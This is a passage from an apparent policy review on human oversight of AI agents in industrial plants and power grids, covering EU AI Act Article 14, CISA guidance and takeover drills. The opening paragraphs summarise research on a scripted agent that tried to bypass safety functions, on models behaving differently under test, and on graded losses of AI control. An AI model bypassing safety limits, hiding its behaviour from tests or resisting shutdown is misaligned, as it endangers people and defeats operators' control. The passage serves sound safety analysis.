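Vyas and Mercangöz came closest to testing a hostile agent. They wrote a program to propose forbidden actions, and their fixed rules blocked it in 12 of 20 cases, including four attempts to bypass a safety function. Because the program followed a script, the test gives little evidence about whether the rules would stop an agent that could try a different approach after each refusal.

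Somani and colleagues also worry that people might respond too slowly. Developers look for dangerous behaviour mainly by testing models before release, but a model may behave differently in a test. Developers and governments have not agreed on what should trigger an emergency response. If an AI system controls many computers or other resources by the time people notice, shutting it down may no longer work. For a plant, this would matter most if the operators depended on the same system to find out what was wrong.

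### How serious, and for how long?

Stix and colleagues grade losses of control over AI by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop. The mildest grade, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm but less economic damage than American agencies require to treat a disaster as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. They based the grades on 12 scenarios from other publications, using economic damage as a rough measure of harm.

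The scale works less well for plants, because severe damage and slow recovery don't always go together. If an AI system had caused the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the blackout would have done far too much damage to count as a deviation. But the grid was running again within a day, so the blackout would not clearly have counted as hard to contain either. An agent that damaged one large transformer might affect fewer people, but for much longer if the company had no spare.

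The same paper also argues more generally that a serious loss of control will happen eventually. AI systems will become more capable, and competition will push companies and governments to use them in riskier settings with wider permissions. At some point, some systems will have enough access to cause a disaster if something triggers it. The trigger could be an AI system pursuing the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction, so giving AI systems the right goals would not remove the danger.

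The argument is persuasive about ordinary malfunctions, because no engineer can promise that they will never happen. But it doesn't include a rate, and the long-run risk depends heavily on the rate. A 2% chance each year adds up to 64% over 50 years, while a 0.02% chance adds up to only 1%. The argument also treats wide access as almost inevitable, although a plant's owner can decide what an agent may change. An agent that can only propose setpoints within narrow limits may malfunction often without endangering anyone.

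### The sceptical case

The main reason for doubt is that plants do not rely on their controllers alone. An agent in charge of the heated tank could set the temperature to 95 °C, but the separate safety system would shut off the steam at 78 °C. Researchers who design agents for plants mostly assume such limits. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), for example, the language model only proposes actions, which a separate program must approve.

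Physical limits help too. An agent cannot open a valve that has no motor, or make a pump deliver more than it was built for. Large tanks heat up slowly, which gives people time to step in. In the temperature tests at the Korean plant, the agents needed about an hour to warm the chamber by a fraction of a degree.

Safety systems help less on a national grid, because a grid has no safe state to shut down to. They also help less against dangers their designers did not foresee.

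Companies are adopting agents slowly as well. Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan says they do not yet let generative AI send commands directly to equipment, and *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes agents for running power systems as still at an early stage. Slow adoption makes an accident less likely in the next year or two. It is less reassuring about the 2030s, because a supplier can add agents to a control system that thousands of plants already use, as Yokogawa did with its learned controller.

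Sceptics can also point out that conventional faults and deliberate attacks have already done the damage that agents might do. A poorly maintained turbine killed 75 people at Sayano-Shushenskaya, and the Spanish grid collapsed without any AI. Darius and colleagues mention a 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine that cut power to about 225,000 households. A company with a limited safety budget would probably prevent more harm today by fixing its alarms, testing its manual controls and securing its networks than by preparing for an agent that disobeys.

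Those measures would also help against agents, since an operator needs working alarms and manual controls whatever caused the trouble. AI may already be making attacks by people more dangerous. Thapa and colleagues describe how attackers can use advanced models to find weaknesses, write convincing messages to staff and plan multi-stage attacks. Plants that have never installed an agent are exposed to these attacks too.

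## Rules and proposals for human oversight in critical infrastructure

Governments have begun to tell companies how people should oversee AI in power grids, water supplies and other essential services, but much of what they ask is voluntary or not yet in force. Nine cybersecurity agencies published voluntary guidance in December 2025. The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for some of these systems, but not before December 2027.

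Both concentrate on one AI system and the people who supervise it, whereas several past failures had wider causes. Data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid because of how different companies' equipment interacted. In San Francisco and Britain, too many machines needed help at once. The experiments on supervisors suggest that people can struggle to recover when a system that has been doing their work fails. A company could fully comply with a rule about a single AI system and still be unprepared for these problems.

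### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the use of AI in the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work, with agencies from five other countries. Under its four principles, companies should understand the AI they plan to use; check that they need it, since established technology may do the job as well; decide who is responsible for it and test it away from the live plant; and build in oversight and failsafes.

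The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because trouble can grow before operators notice it. If an AI system changes the control logic, they advise engineers to add points where a person must step in, such as when a reading passes a safety threshold. The agencies are strictest about large language models, which can invent plausible but false answers. They say these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. An agent like those on the simulated acetone plant might still comply with this advice, since those agents could change setpoints but not the separate safety functions.

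Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should decide in advance how poorly the AI can perform before the process reverts, and include AI failures in their emergency plans. Google's cooling system already had such a fallback in 2018. This advice would not have been enough at Amazon's Tokyo data centre, where the conventional control system failed.

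AI models can also become less accurate as a plant changes, which engineers call drift. The agencies recommend setting safe bounds for the equipment, watching for behaviour outside them and retesting the model regularly. The bounds would have to cover the valve's position as well as the temperature to catch a problem like the scale on the heated tank's coil.

The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, but they set no schedule for practice. In their example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company will judge success by 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness. It has no target for maintenance staff's ability to recognise a failing generator without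 AI.

Companies don't have to follow any of this guidance. It may have most effect through contracts, because the agencies urge buyers to require that operators can disable AI features and that suppliers warn them if the AI turns out to give bad advice. Such terms matter more now that Yokogawa includes AI functions in its standard control system.

### Which systems the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act is binding, but its oversight duties cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This category does not include chemical plants, so it would not cover the AI running a distillation column like the one at Yokkaichi if the plant were in Europe, although some of that AI might still count as high-risk because of EU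 product-safety laws.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The term now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and components whose failure would endanger them. Optimising performance or automating a task does not count as a safety purpose.

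A learned controller that moves valves to save steam is hard to classify, because saving steam is not a safety purpose but the controller's failure could injure someone. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the exemption for optimisers depends on whether their failure would create a health or safety risk.

The European Commission took a narrower view in May, before the amendment. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat an AI system in infrastructure as high-risk only if it directly performs a protective function. On that reading, a European company could let learned controllers run a gas-treatment unit like the one at Fadhili without any of the Act's oversight duties. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Jones Day predicts in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI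 Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) that national authorities will use them as a benchmark, and that the final version will appear before the duties apply.

The draft narrows the category in two more ways. It covers only companies that an EU country has formally identified as critical. Authorities should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm when they judge whether an AI system is a safety component. That is reasonable if the backup is independent, but a company could also avoid the oversight duties by pointing to a backup that shares a weakness with the main system, as the emergency cooling modes in Tokyo did.

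Some of the Commission's examples are hard to tell apart. AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, while AI that looks for anomalies so that an operator can check them is not. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not change a system's classification under the draft, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a person.

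### What Article 14 requires

Suppliers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people should be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They should also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions, and to stop it.

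Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't forbid fully automatic operation. Suppliers can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the company that uses it.

Many of these requirements match features of Google's cooling system. The requirement that people stay aware of automation bias is probably the weakest, because knowing about the bias does not give an operator the time or information to check a decision.

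The article also calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". This suits the heated tank much better than a power grid. A state that is safe for one machine can also be unsafe when many machines are in it, as San Francisco's robotaxis show.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union explained that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Machinery will come under its own legislation, with equivalent AI requirements due by 2 August 2028.

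A supplier that has sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it makes a significant change to the design. It is unclear whether retraining a learned controller would count as a significant change. If it does, a supplier might put off retraining a controller that has drifted.

### Nuclear plants

The Commission's draft excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production because separate laws govern nuclear power. It could still cover AI in a nuclear plant's electrical equipment.

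The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications, following an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, both terms refer to the same technologies, so the new name doesn't mean that reactors use AI more capable than people. The NRC says its regulatory approach is evolving and holds workshops to collect comments on it.

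Existing nuclear guides fit less well as AI systems become more autonomous. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes several gaps. For example, some guides explain how to keep a control room habitable during an accident, with clean air, enough oxygen and low radiation. The magazine suggests that guidance for autonomous plants might concentrate on protecting the equipment instead. That would make sense only if people never had to take over. If they are the fallback, they will most need a habitable control room during an accident that the AI cannot handle.

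Tests done before start-up do not cover what an AI system learns once it is running. According to a commentary in Fierce Network, the NRC now appears to recognise that adaptive AI raises questions about validation and explanation that fixed software did not.

### When approval would take too long

One objection to rules that favour human approval is that some responses must happen before anyone could approve them. In Virginia, each voltage dip lasted about a twentieth of a second, and Spain's grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large trip.

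Even in a slow process, approval can take too long if many requests arrive together. Suppose the flow stops through 50 heated tanks at once, with every steam valve half open. An AI controller asks for permission to close each valve, and two operators spend 30 seconds on each request. A single tank would be no trouble, because its liquid takes twelve minutes to reach the safe limit. With 50 tanks, the last answer would come after

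50 × 30 ÷ 2 = 750 seconds

or twelve and a half minutes. Fortunately, the safety instrumented systems would not wait for it. After about nine and a half minutes, at 78 °C, they would shut off the steam to the 12 tanks whose requests the operators had not yet answered.

The main reply to the objection is that people can approve a response before the emergency, by choosing the trip point and testing the equipment. Neither set of rules prevents this. The CISA guidance advises companies to limit AI control without a person in the loop rather than forbid it, and Article 14 ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

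Engineers who approve an automatic response beforehand still have difficulty foreseeing when it will act. Engineers had approved Spain's load shedding and Virginia's dip counters long in advance, but both made matters worse in circumstances nobody had planned for. A fast response therefore needs to be tested together with the other automatic equipment that may act at the same time.

### Matching autonomy to the situation

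Sharma and Pursiainen propose giving AI more or less freedom depending on the situation. They call this bounded autonomy and describe four arrangements that a company could combine or switch between.

| Arrangement | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | Nothing during routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds, stopping a cascade |
| On the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Steady running, predicting maintenance needs |
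| In the loop | Approve each important action | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network |
| In command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Large failures and other crises |

The proposal addresses the objection about speed by leaving the fastest responses to machines, provided that fixed limits and a fallback keep them safe. Sharma and Pursiainen draw partly on two international technical documents, one on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions and the other on checking that people can observe the system and take control of it. They think a company should give AI more autonomy only if people can still monitor it, interrupt it and take over in time.

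In Spain, this approach would have meant switching shunt reactors automatically as the voltage rose, and asking people to approve the steps to restore power. But somebody has to recognise which situation the plant is in. A control room that waited for clear signs of a crisis before changing arrangements would have acted too late, because every voltage was still within the Spanish limits at 12:30 on the day of the blackout, less than four minutes before the grid collapsed.

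Each change of arrangement may also require a person to take over, which would bring the problems seen in the experiments on supervisors. People would often have to take over in unfamiliar situations, where Sharma and Pursiainen themselves expect AI to be least predictable and stress to impair human judgement. Their examples are mostly robots that inspect pipelines, power lines and other equipment, so it is uncertain how well the scheme would work for AI that runs a chemical process.

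### Proving that people can run the plant

Some writers on AI safety favour a stricter rule, under which a company should have to prove that its staff can run a plant without AI before it switches the AI on. In one version, staff would have to run the plant for 72 hours within safety and quality limits. The company would define in advance what triggers a handover, such as implausible sensor readings, oscillating control actions, or an operator's sense that something is wrong. Operators could switch the AI off on their own authority. After a failure, the AI would at first return only as an adviser, while people ran the plant and compared its proposals with their own decisions.

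The company would also need a deadline for reaching stable manual control, for example 30 minutes, though that would be far too long for the heated tank. Either the deadline has to suit the process, or an automatic fallback has to keep the plant safe until people are ready.

Taken literally, the requirement would ban AI from some jobs that people cannot do by hand, such as adjusting the cooling of AI chips within seconds. A more workable version would accept a conventional controller as the fallback, if the company had tested it and staff knew how to supervise it.

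One successful drill would prove little. Crews that fail one takeover in five would still pass a single drill 80% of the time, and would pass five in a row about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that its crews fail less than one takeover in ten, a company would need 29 successes without a failure, since

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

Taking AI off a working plant 29 times would be expensive and possibly dangerous, so the company would have to do most of the drills on a simulator.

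The proposal's main weakness is that it tests staff just before the AI takes over, when they are most likely to pass. At Yokkaichi, a test in early 2022 would have proved much less than one after four years of automatic running. Companies would therefore have to repeat the test, perhaps every year and whenever many experienced operators leave.

### Neighbouring plants and simultaneous failures

The table compares the rules and proposals on three matters that have caused trouble in practice.

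| Rule or proposal | Interaction between companies | Enough people for simultaneous events | Practised takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | Warns of cascades, but asks for no joint tests | Sets no staffing level | Recommends training, without a schedule |
| EU AI Act | Classifies each AI system separately | Sets no number for infrastructure | Requires a way to intervene, but no drills |
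| Bounded autonomy | Recognises cascades, but gives no method for preventing them | Considers workload, but sets no number | Recommends exercises and simulators |
| Proof of human fallback | Only if companies hold drills together | Only if the drill switches off all the AI at once | Yes, if companies repeat it |

None of the four would require companies to compare the settings of equipment that affects a neighbour's plant. NERC's draft standards for data centres come closer, since they cover the coordination of protective settings.

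The EU's emphasis on direct harm makes interaction effects especially easy to miss, because they are usually indirect. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of an AI system that forecasts imbalances on a power grid. It acknowledges that the system's errors could mislead electricity traders and affect the grid's stability, but classes the system as not high-risk because it has no direct link to the harm. The focus on companies that a government has identified as critical could leave another gap. Ten companies that each control 300 megawatts of batteries might all be too small to qualify, but if they used the same AI model, they could switch 3,000 megawatts at the same moment.

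The rules also do little to make sure people practise stepping in. Article 14 requires a system that people can interrupt, but an operator may have a stop button and never have used it. The Omnibus weakened a more general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI instead of ensuring it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

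Article 14 does set a minimum number of people for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on camera footage. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A fixed number would make less sense for infrastructure, where the number of people needed depends on how much can fail at once. Regulators could instead require companies to calculate how many people they need.

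The old routine at Yokkaichi, for example, required valve adjustments every 15 minutes for 72 hours, or 288 rounds. If each round takes three minutes, one person can look after five such columns. If a faulty software update disabled all the learned controllers at a plant with ten columns, the plant would need two people on every shift for this work alone. A drill that switched off one controller at a time would not reveal the need for the second person. If the same update reached several companies, they might all have to wait for the same few engineers from the supplier, much as Britain's stranded trains waited for 18 technicians.
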